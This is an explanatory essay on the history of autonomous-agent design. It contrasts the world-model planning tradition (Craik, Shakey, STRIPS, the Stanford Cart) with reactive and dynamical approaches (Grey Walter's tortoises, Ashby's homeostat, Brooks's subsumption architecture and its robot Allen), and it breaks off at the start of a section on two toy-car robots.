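# Do autonomous agents need internal models of the world? Brooks's subsumption architecture and the dynamical-systems alternative

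## Two early ways of building an agent, up to 1985

An autonomous agent, such as an animal or some robots, senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some end, without being steered from moment to moment. Since the 1940s psychologists, engineers and philosophers have disagreed about what such a system needs inside it. One tradition explains an agent's success by an internal model of the world that the agent consults before it acts, while a rival tradition explains it by the continuous interaction of controller, body and surroundings, with no central model. The rival tradition is best known from Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist whose "subsumption" robots appeared from the mid-1980s, and from the cognitive scientists who described behaviour with the mathematics of dynamical systems in the 1990s. Researchers in both traditions had built working machines long before Brooks's robots.

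A robot that drives along a corridor half a metre from the left-hand wall is wall-following, which Erann Gat, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, counts among the classic simple robot behaviours. Much of the history below also comes from Gat's paper *On Three-Layer Architectures*. An engineer can make a robot follow a wall in two quite different ways.

The map robot stores a floor plan that records the line of the wall and the robot's own estimated position. A planner draws a path parallel to the wall at half a metre, the motors carry it out, and the robot counts wheel turns to update its estimated position. The rule robot has a range sensor pointing left and a single instruction to veer towards the wall if the sensor reads more than half a metre and away if it reads less, more sharply when the error is larger. It stores nothing, and engineers call a machine like this reactive,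 meaning that it acts on current sensor readings with little or no stored information.

Each robot fails where the other does well. If somebody pushes a cupboard against the wall, the rule robot steers around it, while the map robot drives into it unless fresh sensing corrects the floor plan in time. But sonar can bounce off a smooth wall the way light bounces off a mirror, so that no echo comes back. The rule robot then veers towards the wall because it no longer detects it. Gat remarks that a robot in this situation might do well to remember that there was a wall a little while ago and conclude that it is probably still there.

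A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has been given one, to an action. Both robots have a policy, although the rule robot's fits on one line and the map robot's uses a planner. The term applies however the agent gets from observation to action.

The rule robot's sensor reading covaries with the distance to the wall, meaning that this internal state changes along with something outside. Covariation is common. The length of a metal rail, for example, covaries with temperature. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. The wall line on the stored floor plan is fairly clearly a representation, since the map robot relies on it when the wall is out of sensor range, and it can be false. It is much less clear whether the rule robot's reading is one. The robot uses the reading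 because it tracks distance, but the reading never stands in for a wall that is out of range. Philosophers have argued over very similar cases.

A world model is internal information sufficient to predict what the world will do next, given an action. A floor plan alone is not enough. If a robot can also calculate its change of position from its wheel turns, it has a small world model, because it can work out where ten more turns would put it without making them. Pang and Sayama (2026) make the same point in *Business World Model*: a world model is more than a static description, since an agent can run it forward in time to explore "what if" questions.

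Arguments about agents and models often confuse three questions. The design question is whether engineers should build models in. The answer depends on the job and can change when sensors or computers get cheaper. For a robot that keeps half a metre from a wall, it depends on details such as whether people move the furniture and how glossy the paint is. The explanatory question is whether an explanation of behaviour must cite representations. An explanation of why the rule robot stays at half a metre can seem complete while mentioning only a sensor reading, a turn and a wall. The dispute is over whether explanations of this kind can also account for an infant reaching for a toy. The necessity question is whether a competent agent must contain a model, whatever its builder intended.

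These questions can have different answers. An engineer might build a controller without a model, train it on enough corridors, and end up with a controller that contains one. The answer would then be "no" to the design question and "yes" to the necessity question. Even a proof that every competent agent contains a model would not by itself show that the model helps explain what the agent does.

### The small-scale model

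The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the representational view its classic statement in his 1943 book *The Nature of Explanation*. He proposed that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of outside reality and of its own possible actions. With this model it can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. The organism translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back, as when an engineer's calculation leads to a bridge. For Craik, a model must work in the same way as the thing it models, but it need not look like it. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an array of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea. Its parts combine their motions in the way the components of a tide combine, so it can plot next month's tide.

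Pang and Sayama count Craik among the forerunners of the world models that AI researchers now train. They also include the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats in a maze learn something like a map and that chains of stimulus and response could not explain their behaviour. Both men were answering the explanatory question, and neither had a machine that used an internal model.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs, and in a 1975 lecture they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system holds patterns called symbols, assembles them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, alter, copy and destroy those structures. A structure designates an object if having the structure lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient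 means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that engineers could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

The second half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis seems to answer the necessity question, but they offered it as an empirical claim, supported by the record of AI programs and by studies of people solving problems, and did not try to prove it. It also covers only general intelligence, so a robot that just follows walls is not a counterexample.

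In robotics this picture became a standard design called sense-model-plan-act (Gat calls it sense-plan-act). A sensing system turns raw camera or sonar data into a world model, a planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Gat notes that information flows one way, from the sensors through the model and plan to the motors. He also compares carrying out a plan to running a computer program, which is easy, and therefore uninteresting, compared with writing one. On this view, any intelligence the robot has must be in the planner, and until about 1985 researchers worked almost exclusively on planning and world modelling.

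### Shakey fetches a box

The first robot to fully embody the design was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built and ran between 1966 and 1972. Nilsson (1984) collected the project's technical reports in *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey was a wheeled platform about three feet by two, carrying a rack of electronics, a television camera, a range finder and a set of touch whiskers, with a radio link to a large computer that did nearly all the computing. One of the ground rules the team set in 1966 was that the robot's environment should be large. The team held that this forced them to consider only efficient internal representations of the world.

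The team also simplified that world. It consisted of about half a dozen rooms holding boxes and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. They lit the rooms evenly to remove shadows, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and ran a dark moulding along the foot of the walls for the camera to detect.

Shakey's world model was a list of statements in first-order predicate calculus, a formal language for stating facts about objects and their relations. The statements recorded such things as the robot's coordinates in feet, the position of each wall face, and which rooms a door joined and whether it was open. Every routine read this list and many updated it. The list was therefore a central representation, meaning a single description of the world that all parts of an agent consult. The first version of the software had kept two models, a grid map and a set of logical statements. The team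 found it a burden to maintain both, so the rewritten system had one logical model, with grids attached to its rooms and walls to mark what the robot had not yet explored. In the final experiments the model began with 170 statements, far more than earlier automatic problem solvers had handled.

The planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson described in full in *STRIPS* (1971). STRIPS represents each action as an operator with a precondition that must hold before the action is possible, a delete list of facts the action makes untrue, and an add list of facts it makes true. It plans using means-ends analysis, a method from Newell and Simon's earlier General Problem Solver. It finds the difference between the current model and the goal, selects an operator that would reduce that difference, and makes the operator's precondition a new goal.

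One small example in the SRI reports has three rooms in a row, R1, R2 and R3. Door D1 joins R1 to R2, and door D2 joins R2 to R3. The robot is in R1 and a box is in R2. The goal is to get any box into R1. The robot has two operators, one for going through a door and one for pushing an object through a door.

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the facts in the model and fails. The proof would go through if the model said that the box was in R1.
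2. It searches the add lists for an operator that could supply this fact. Pushing the box through a door into R1 would do it.
3. The precondition of that push becomes the new goal: the robot and the box must be in the same room, and a door must join that room to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 is the right door, so the only missing fact is that the robot is in R2.
4. Going through a door into R2 would supply it. The precondition is that the robot be in a room with a door to R2, and this the program can prove at once, because the robot is in R1 and D1 joins the two.
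5. STRIPS now applies the operators to the model in order and checks that the goal follows from the final version.

| Action | Precondition | Deleted facts | Added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through D1 from R1 to R2 | Robot in R1; D1 joins R1 to R2 | Robot in R1 | Robot in R2 |
| Push box through D1 from R2 to R1 | Robot in R2; box in R2; D1 joins R2 to R1 | Robot in R2; box in R2 | Robot in R1; box in R1 |

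The program works backwards from the goal, and the robot then carries out the plan from the beginning. Until the robot moves, everything in the table happens inside the model. This is a very literal form of Craik's "trying out", in which the program works through a sequence of hypothetical worlds that differ by a few lines of text.

The add and delete lists were also a way around the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named in 1969. Cordell Green's earlier planner worked entirely by logical proof, with the effects of each action written as axioms. His axiom for moving specifies that a robot that goes from one place to another ends up at the second place, but the planner cannot infer from this that a box across the room stays put. As Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in *STRIPS*, the programmer has to add an axiom saying that objects keep their positions when the robot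 moves, and similar axioms for every other relation that an action leaves unchanged. The planner may then have to prove, after each imagined step, that the box is still where it was. Ten actions and a hundred relations could require close to a thousand such axioms. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by listing only what an action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. Because a fact such as "box 1 is next to box 2" has to be deleted when box 1 moves, they also linked every derived fact to the basic facts it depended on. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call the result a practical solution. It works to the extent that the lists are complete and only the robot changes anything.

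The SRI group knew that other people could change the robot's environment. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, by John Munson of SRI (1971), started from the premise that no software could fully model that environment, so the robot would have to monitor whether its plan was succeeding. In Shakey, a program called PLANEX did this monitoring. After each action, it checked the model for the latest step of the plan whose preconditions now held, and carried out that step. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by luck.

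One experiment, which the team later filmed, tested this deliberately. The task, typed in English at a terminal, was to block a particular doorway with a particular box. The route led through a room whose contents were listed as unknown in the model, and the experimenters put an extra box in front of that room's far door. A vision routine detected that the path was blocked. Another measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and added it to the model, along with the assumption (made "perhaps optimistically", according to the report) that the robot could push it. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work by way of another room, and the robot went round. Whether the robot took such checking pictures depended on the model, though, and the model included a statement that nothing new would turn up in any of the other rooms.

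Shakey also followed its design less strictly than the diagrams suggest. Its touch reflexes stopped it when a whisker met an obstacle, unless a program overrode them. Its routine for getting through a doorway was a short list of conditions, each paired with an action. The software repeatedly went through the list from the top and carried out the action for the first condition that held. This is close to how the rule robot worked, except that Shakey's conditions referred to its stored model.

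### A metre every ten minutes

The SRI reports say that Shakey "moves very slowly", and give this as a reason for letting programmers issue a command and do something else while it moved. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that on a very good day Shakey could form and execute a plan for moving about and pushing blocks "over a period of hours" (Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*). Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the 2017 retrospective, guessed that it travelled less than a kilometre in total.

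Moravec developed the Stanford Cart in the 1970s and reported the results in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (1983). The Cart was a camera on wheels that a remote computer drove through rooms full of obstacles. At every stop, the camera slid along a track half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out about thirty distinctive patches in the middle picture, found them in the other eight, and used their shifts to calculate how far away each one was. From these points it built a model of the obstacles and planned a path between them. It then drove the Cart about three-quarters of a metre along the path, stopped, and repeated the process.

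Each cycle took ten to fifteen minutes, so the Cart covered three to five metres an hour, and a 20-metre course took about five hours. The two long indoor runs went nearly perfectly, though a failing battery and a heavily loaded computer cut the second one short. The Cart did worse outdoors. The program was so slow that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves, and it tended to track their sharp edges. It underestimated how far the Cart had travelled, recorded the same obstacles twice in different positions, and treated an open path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to clear the model, and the Cart then ran into a cardboard icosahedron.

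This is a clear example of what Gat considers the basic problem with sense-model-plan-act, which is that stored information goes out of date while the robot is still working on it. Gat adds that if one step of a plan doesn't go as the planner expected, the later steps run in the wrong circumstances. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button. From 1986 on, Brooks argued that the sense-model-plan-act design was itself the mistake.

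The Cart's record doesn't establish that much. By Moravec's breakdown, about five of the fifteen minutes went on digitising pictures, because the equipment was so unreliable that the program took thirty raw images to get one good one. Another five went on low-level vision, and only the last five covered the world model, the path planning and the diagrams that the program drew of its own reasoning. He expected faster hardware to cut the first two shares to a small fraction of what they were. He also traced the outdoor confusion largely to an oversight. The program already predicted how far each command should have moved the Cart, but it didn't use the prediction when it threw out mismatched patches. He changed the program to use it there, which gave the robot's model of itself a larger role, and almost all the position errors went away when he re-ran the recorded outdoor pictures.

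The machines of the 1970s show that building a model and planning with it was very slow on the computers of the time, and that a model goes out of date if it takes too long to build, but not that the approach had to stay slow. Kuipers and colleagues report that by November 2014 three robots at Carnegie Mellon, which they count among Shakey's descendants, had together driven 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings on their own. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) credit the Shakey project with prompting A*, the search algorithm that most route-finding software still uses in some form. Most modern planners still describe actions the way STRIPS, the project's planner, did.

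### Tortoises

The other line of work was older than Shakey, and Shakey's builders knew about it. A planning text reproduced in *Shakey*, an online history of the project, lists Grey Walter's turtles among the machines that had brought robot-building to "the beginning of a new chapter". In its 1966 ground rules, the team then set such machines aside, writing that others had built automata controlled by "relatively few, simple, onboard logic circuits", whereas the essence of this project was control by a full-scale programmable computer.

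William Grey Walter was a neurophysiologist in Bristol and one of the British founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He built his first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949. Each was a three-wheeled vehicle under a shell, with two motors, two amplifying valves and two sensors: a photocell that turned with the front wheel, and a contact that closed when something pushed the shell. Walter later wrote that the first idea for a free-moving, goal-seeking machine came from a wartime conversation with Craik, so Craik influenced both traditions.

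In outline, the circuit ran both motors in the dark, so the front wheel kept turning and the tortoise looped across the floor while its photocell swept the room. When the cell caught a moderate light, the circuit cut the steering motor and the tortoise ran straight towards the lamp. If it drifted off course and the cell lost the light, the steering motor came back on and the search resumed. Very bright light also switched the steering back on, so the tortoise swerved away when it got close. A knock on the shell turned the amplifier into an oscillator, and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was clear of the obstacle. As the battery ran down, the circuit grew less sensitive, and a lamp that would earlier have repelled the tortoise now attracted it. Walter put a bright lamp and a charger in a hutch, so that a tortoise with a low battery returned there to recharge.

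Nothing in the tortoise's circuit records where its hutch is. The tortoise goes there when its voltage falls, because the drop changes how the circuit responds to the same lamp. An observer would still say that it knows where the hutch is, so for the explanatory question the tortoise was an early warning against inferring a stored plan from movement that looks purposeful. The evidence was thin by later standards, mostly demonstrations and long-exposure photographs of a light fixed to the shell. Walter also could not have given the tortoise a new task, such as fetching a box from the next room, because it had no means of receiving one, whereas Shakey accepted new tasks typed in English.

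The two kinds of machine also differ in when they respond to their surroundings. The computer scientist Herbert Jaeger notes that in the standard picture of digital computing, a machine takes an input, computes without further input, and then delivers an output, whereas brains interact continuously with their surroundings (Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*). The Cart fits the digital picture because it computed for ten minutes between observations, while the tortoise's photocell acted on its motors the whole time.

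### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, supplied the theory that Walter's machines lacked and built a machine of his own, the homeostat. He finished it in 1948 and explained it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet and needle on top, and each unit was designed to keep its needle near the middle of its range. The position of each needle set the size of an electric current, which ran through coils in the other three units and back through a coil in the same unit, so every magnet pushed on every other. Knobs set the strength and direction of each push.

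The homeostat illustrates the basic terms of dynamical systems theory. A state variable is a quantity whose value the theory describes at each moment. The homeostat has four, the positions of its needles. A dynamical system is a set of state variables with a rule for how each one changes over time, depending on the others. A trajectory is the path the variables trace from a given starting point. A coupling is a link through which the variables of one system affect how another system changes, such as the wires between the homeostat's units.

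Take just two units, and ignore the inertia of the magnets. Call the needle positions x₁ and x₂, with zero as the middle, and let w be the strength of the link between them, the same in both directions. The rule for the first needle is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + w·x₂

and the rule for the second is the same with the labels swapped. The left side is the speed at which the needle moves. The first term on the right pulls the needle back towards the middle, harder the further out it is. The second term is the push from the other unit.

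When w is 0.5 and the two needles start at 1 and 0, they stand at about 0.21 and 0.16 after two units of time, and both are within 0.03 of the middle after six. They settle in the middle from any other start too. The middle is therefore an attractor, a state that a dynamical system settles into from nearby starting points. In other systems an attractor may be a repeating cycle. When w is 1.5 and the needles start from the same positions, both stand at about 1.36 after two units of time and are speeding up, and they stop only when they reach the end of their range. If they start on the other side, they move to the opposite end.

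When w is below 1, there is one attractor, in the middle. Above 1, the middle no longer attracts, and there are two attractors, one with both needles at the left stop and one with both at the right. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of attractors that results from a small change in a parameter. Turning the knob from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the needles a bit slower to settle, but turning it from 0.95 to 1.05 makes them settle at one of the stops instead of in the middle.

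The homeostat was more than a set of coupled needles because it could change its own connections. If a needle left its safe range and stayed out, a relay tripped and moved a stepping switch to its next position, which changed the strengths and directions of the pushes on that unit. Ashby had filled the switch positions with random values. Each of the four units had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping as long as any needle was out of range, and stopped when the machine reached a combination with an attractor inside the limits. Ashby called this property ultrastability.

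Ashby tested the homeostat by letting it settle and then reversing one of its connections by hand, so that a push that had steadied a needle now drove it outwards. The switches stepped until the machine settled again with different wiring. In another trial he tied two magnets together with a fine glass rod so that they had to move side by side, and the homeostat again settled into a stable arrangement, although nobody had programmed a response to the rod. Ashby treated some units as the organism and the rest as its environment, and on that view the machine was an agent adapting to changes in its surroundings.

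Self-organisation is the rise of an overall pattern from interactions among parts, with no part directing it. The homeostat fits that description, since no unit has any information about the whole and stability is a property of all four units together. However, Ashby argued in 1962 that strictly speaking no system organises itself, because whatever changes a system's rule must lie outside that system. In the homeostat, the random switches lie outside the system of needles and change its rule.

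He also saw that blind search would scale badly. Suppose a thousand parts each have a 50% chance of being right on any trial, with one trial a second. If all of them have to come right on the same trial, the expected wait is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, hundreds of orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. If each part can keep its success while the others go on searching, the expected wait is only about 2,000 seconds, even if the parts are taken one at a time. A large adaptive system would therefore have to consist of mostly independent parts, whereas every unit in the homeostat was wired to every other.

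The homeostat does not predict anything or try out an action before taking it, so by Craik's standard it has no model. But the switch settings that survive a search suit the world the machine is wired into, so they at least covary with that world. Ashby came to think the relation was stronger than covariation, and in 1970 he and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

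## How the subsumption architecture works

Ashby had concluded that a large adaptive system would have to consist of mostly independent parts. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks arrived at a robot controller of roughly that kind, with the practical aim of keeping a robot behaving sensibly when one of its parts failed or fell behind. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, explained this aim with a comparison that Joel Moses had used for programming languages. A typical robot controller is like a diamond, because a single flaw ruins it. An animal brain is more like a ball of mud to which evolution keeps adding lumps. If one lump fails, what remains is a smaller, less capable ball of mud.

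That working paper only sketched the design. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) set it out in full, named it the subsumption architecture and reported the first runs on a real robot. Brooks listed nine "dogmatic principles" behind the design. One was that his group would not build an artificial environment for the robot, such as the painted boxes and dark mouldings that Shakey relied on. Another, from Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the physical symbol system hypothesis, was that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment rather than a complex controller.

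### Slicing by behaviour

According to Brooks, robot builders, including those of Shakey and the Stanford Cart, usually divided a controller into the stages of sense-model-plan-act. These stages form a chain, so the robot can do nothing until some version of every stage exists. Anyone who later improves one stage must either leave its connections to the neighbouring stages unchanged or change those stages too.

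Brooks divided the robot's control system by what an observer would see the robot doing. One part keeps the robot from bumping into things, another makes it wander, and each connects sensors to motors. He called the successive classes of behaviour "levels of competence" and listed eight. By the 1986 paper, his group had reached the third level.

| Level | What the robot can do | Progress in the 1986 paper |
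|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid touching things, whether or not they move | Running on the robot |
| 1 | Wander about without hitting anything | Running on the robot |
| 2 | Pick out distant places that look reachable and head for them | Partly built, with sonar standing in for vision |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes from place to place | Not built |
| 4 | Notice changes in surroundings that normally stay the same | Not built |
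| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them | Not built |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans to change the world | Not built |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit | Not built |

Each level is more restrictive than the one before. A robot that wanders without hitting anything also avoids contact, but a robot can avoid contact by standing still. Brooks's 1985 working paper had a shorter list that started with wandering. In it he guessed that a housecat might perform at about the level of noticing changes, and he said that not every level depends on the one below it and that other orders would work.

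Levels 3 to 7 include much the same functions as Shakey's software. In 1986 Brooks still intended robots to have maps and plans. In his nine principles, he describes map-making as crucially important and requires the robot to model the world in three dimensions. But whereas a sense-model-plan-act robot can't move until it has a world model, Brooks would add a map to a robot that could already get around without one.

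A layer is a network that takes the robot up to the next level by connecting sensing to action and, together with any layers beneath it, producing one more kind of behaviour. The builders first make a complete controller for level 0, debug it thoroughly and never alter it again. They then add layer 1, a separate network wired into layer 0 so that it can read the data passing between layer 0's parts and replace it with its own messages. Layer 0 continues to run as before. The builders add layer 2 in the same way, without altering the first two. If somebody removes the top layer, or it breaks, the remaining layers still work as a controller. Each new layer can have its own processor, so adding it doesn't slow down the old ones.

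The original memo version, Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), includes the complete program for three layers. Each component is tagged with its layer, so the programmers could load level 0 alone, or levels 0 and 1, from the same file. Brooks wrote that he was not completely happy with one exception to the clean separation of layers. He had given the level 0 motor component a status output that nothing at level 0 uses, because layer 2 would need it. The 1986 version has a similar spare output. A builder can leave a lower layer unchanged only if it already provides the outputs that higher layers will need.

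Brooks claimed several advantages for the scheme. The most distinctive is that it can handle several goals at once. His example is a robot that inspects railway sleepers. When it hears a train, getting off the track matters far more than finishing the inspection, but it must still keep its balance on the way. A planner would have to decide early which goal to pursue, whereas each layer in a layered controller works on its own goal all the time. The controller chooses between them only at the end, when messages from different layers reach the same wire.

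### The machines inside a layer

A layer consists of small processors, which Brooks called modules, that send each other messages along wires. Each module is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a small number of states and fixed rules determine when it moves to another. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, is a finite state machine with two states, locked and unlocked. Brooks added timers and registers, which store values, and later called the result an augmented finite state machine. Every incoming wire ends in a register, where each new message overwrites the last. Timers allow a machine to change state after a set delay as well as when a message arrives.

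A module can have four kinds of state, and the module called Avoid has one of each. Avoid receives two inputs, a force that represents the push of nearby obstacles and a heading from another module. It produces a movement command.

1. An event dispatch waits. It can wait for messages, for a timer to run out, or for some combination. Avoid waits until both a force and a heading have arrived.
2. A side effect computes a value and stores it inside the machine. Avoid adds the force and the heading together and keeps the result.
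3. A conditional dispatch applies a test and goes to one of two states, depending on the answer. Avoid tests whether the result is large enough to act on, which in practice means a movement lasting at least a second. If it isn't, Avoid goes back to waiting.
4. An output computes a message and sends it. Avoid converts the stored result into a movement command, sends it and goes back to waiting.

The machines don't run in step, and a sender gets no acknowledgement. If a second message arrives before the receiving machine has read the first, the first is lost. Brooks wrote that this "actually happens quite often". Losing a report of where the obstacles are does little harm, because the next report would have replaced it anyway. A lost message would do a lot of harm in a system like STRIPS, where a single missing fact can make a plan wrong.

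The machines also share no memory. Each machine in Brooks's design can use only what arrives on its own wires and what it has stored itself, whereas Shakey's routines all read one list. No machine in a layer supervises the others.

None of the modules needed more than eight states, but they called ordinary Lisp programs to do the real geometry, such as adding up forces. The 1985 memo calls this "the bug in this idea". Brooks estimated there that about sixty very simple processors, arranged in a ring to mirror the space around the robot, could do the hard computation for any one module. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later programming language for these robots in which a register usually holds no more than eight bits, and reports that programs in this language had run on processors with as little as 128 bytes of memory. Machines within a group that produces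 one behaviour can share registers, but groups can still communicate only by messages.

### How one layer overrides another

An upper layer can interfere with a lower one by inhibiting a machine's outputs or suppressing its inputs. When a signal arrives on an inhibiting wire, any message the machine sends on that output for a set time is lost. A suppressing signal also blocks the usual messages on an input for a set time, but it passes into the machine in their place. The machine treats it like any other message, since nothing on it shows where it came from.

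Neither suppression nor inhibition stops the lower layer from computing. Its machines keep reading sensors and sending messages, though some of the messages are blocked. When the block ends, the next message gets through, and the lower layer doesn't need to be restarted or updated.

The set time mattered because it could be long. In the 1986 design, each connection had its own fixed duration. In the paper's example, one message from Avoid takes over, for 20 seconds, an input of the module that turns the robot. If Avoid failed immediately after sending it, the level 0 module that normally uses that input would stay cut off for the rest of the 20 seconds. The 1985 memo had a blunter device, a module called Grabber that blocked several lower-layer connections so that layer 2 could control the motors. Brooks noted that this would leave the robot unable to avoid approaching objects for two seconds.

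By 1990, Brooks had changed the rule so that a message blocks a wire only briefly, and an upper layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control (Brooks 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*). The clocks in most of the robots tick every 0.04 seconds. A machine can send at most one message per tick on a wire, and each suppressing or inhibiting message blocks the wire for two ticks.

Suppose an upper layer takes over a wire, sends a message at every tick, and then fails just after the message at 0.40 seconds. That message holds the wire for another 0.08 seconds, until 0.48 seconds. A lower machine that sends at every tick will then get its next message through within 0.04 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre a second covers 4 centimetres in the 0.08 seconds, compared with 10 metres in 20 seconds if nothing else stops it.

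In Brooks's first sketch, a layer was supposed to notice when it could not do its job and hand control down to the next one. Under the 1990 rule, no component has to detect the failure, because a layer's control lapses by default when it stops sending commands. But the rule protects only against a layer that stops sending. A faulty layer that sends bad commands at every tick keeps control of the wire. How much damage it can do depends on where its wires attach to the lower layers, as Allen, Brooks's first robot to use the design, illustrates.

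### Allen

Allen was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall, with three wheels that steered together, two cameras, and a ring of twelve sonar sensors around its body. Nearly all the computing ran on a separate Lisp machine, a workstation built to run the Lisp programming language. The 1986 paper describes a radio link between the two, but *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987), a progress report on the group's first four robots, describes a cable.

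In layer 0, six modules turn the sonar readings into wheel commands.

1. Sonar takes the twelve distance readings, discards invalid ones and sends out the direction and distance of each obstacle, measured from the robot. Brooks called this a map, but it covers a single moment and the next set of readings replaces it.
2. Collide receives this map and sends a halt message if there is something directly ahead. It does so whether or not the robot is moving, and if the robot is standing still the message has no effect.
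3. Feelforce receives the same map. It treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together.
4. Runaway compares the total force with a threshold. If the force is large enough, Runaway converts it into a command to turn by a certain angle and then go forward a certain distance.
5. Turn rotates the robot on the spot, then passes the command on to Forward. After that it ignores new commands.
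6. Forward drives the robot ahead and stops early if a halt message arrives. When the robot is idle again, a message from Forward resets Turn, which can then accept another command.

With only these modules running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives.

Layer 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid adds that heading to the force from Feelforce, and the resulting command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. Layer 1 thus reuses the force computed in layer 0 and replaces only the last step. Collide works as before, so a wandering robot will still stop before it hits a wall.

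The following numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Let x point forward from the robot and y to its left, and let an obstacle at distance d metres push with a force of 1/d². One obstacle is 1 metre ahead and another is 2 metres to the left. The first pushes straight back with a force of (−1, 0). The second pushes to the right with a quarter of that strength, (0, −0.25). Feelforce adds them:

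(−1, 0) + (0, −0.25) = (−1, −0.25)

The size of this force is √(1 + 0.0625), or about 1.03. If that is above Runaway's threshold, layer 0 alone would turn the robot about 166 degrees to its right and drive it away.

Now suppose that Wander has produced a heading to the left, which counts as a force of (0, 1). Avoid adds this to the result from Feelforce:

(−1, −0.25) + (0, 1) = (−1, 0.75)

This points backwards and to the left, so the robot turns about 143 degrees to its left. If it then drove straight, it would pass about 1.6 metres from the second obstacle. The random heading affects where the robot goes, but the obstacle ahead still affects it more.

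The example also shows why one command has to replace the other. Runaway's command is 166 degrees to the right and Avoid's is 143 degrees to the left. If Turn averaged the two angles, it would point the robot about 11 degrees to the right of straight ahead, roughly toward the nearer obstacle. The layers can safely combine their influences as forces, before a command is issued, because adding forces takes direction into account.

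Brooks reported that fleeing and halting together let the robot work with a wide range of force functions and with very coarsely calibrated sonar. In the 1985 memo, whose design he tested only in simulation, the force weakened with the fifth power of distance. With that force, the obstacle on the left in the example would push with a force of about 0.03, and the robot would turn about 136 degrees to the left instead of 143.

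Layer 2 contains a small planner that makes the robot head for distant places. The layer's modules run in a loop. Status reports whether the robot is busy and, after each movement, how far the wheels have turned. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook starts a search for a new destination and inhibits Wander so that the robot doesn't drift off during the search. Brooks had not finished Stereo, which was supposed to find corridors of free space with the two cameras, and a sonar-based substitute usually picked the most distant point in the room. Look filters out poor candidates and sends a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan then produces headings towards the goal, which suppress Wander's, while Integrate adds up the reported movements. When the total is close enough to the goal, Pathplan stops producing headings and the suppression ends.

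Pathplan sends its headings to Avoid rather than directly to the motors. There they suppress the random headings from Wander, and Avoid bends them around obstacles as it would any other heading. Even a badly wrong heading from Pathplan therefore can't send the robot straight into a wall. But because Avoid changes the headings, the robot often doesn't go where Pathplan points it, so Pathplan has to rely on the wheel reports to correct its course.

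On the real robot, Allen, faulty sonar readings sometimes led layer 2 to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen drove towards it until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. Avoid then stopped issuing commands and the robot sat still, "defeated by the obstacle". After a few seconds, Whenlook responded to the idleness by starting a search for a new goal. No module had detected that the goal was unreachable. The robot recovered because Whenlook responds to idleness in the same way whether the robot is stuck or has reached its goal.

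Allen wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks conceded that the moving obstacles "have, however, been careful to move slowly". When people walked in front of it on its way to a goal, it took a detour and still reached the goal, squeezing between closely spaced obstacles if necessary. Brooks had first run the controller in a simulator that added errors of up to five per cent to the robot's turns and movements and let sonar beams glance off walls. He considered this realism essential, since a simpler simulator would have led to the wrong control programs. These results are respectable for 1986, and Allen reacted to people as they moved, which the Cart could not do. But they come from one robot over a few hours, and its only tasks were avoiding collisions and reaching a spot across the room.

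Layer 2 also stores a running total, in Integrate, of how far the robot has travelled since it chose its goal. This total is a representation, because Pathplan uses it to stand for that distance and it is wrong whenever the wheels slip. Only Pathplan reads it, so it isn't a central representation. It isn't a world model, because Integrate only adds up past movements.

### Three layers on one chip

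After noticing how simple Allen's machines were, Brooks's group stopped adding layers to the robot for a while and tried to find out how little hardware the design needed. They took two identical toy cars, Tom and Jerry, and replaced the headlights and tail-lights with infrared sensors, three at the front and one at the back. Each sensor produced a single bit indicating whether something was closer than a certain distance. That distance was much shorter for the front middle sensor than for its neighbours.

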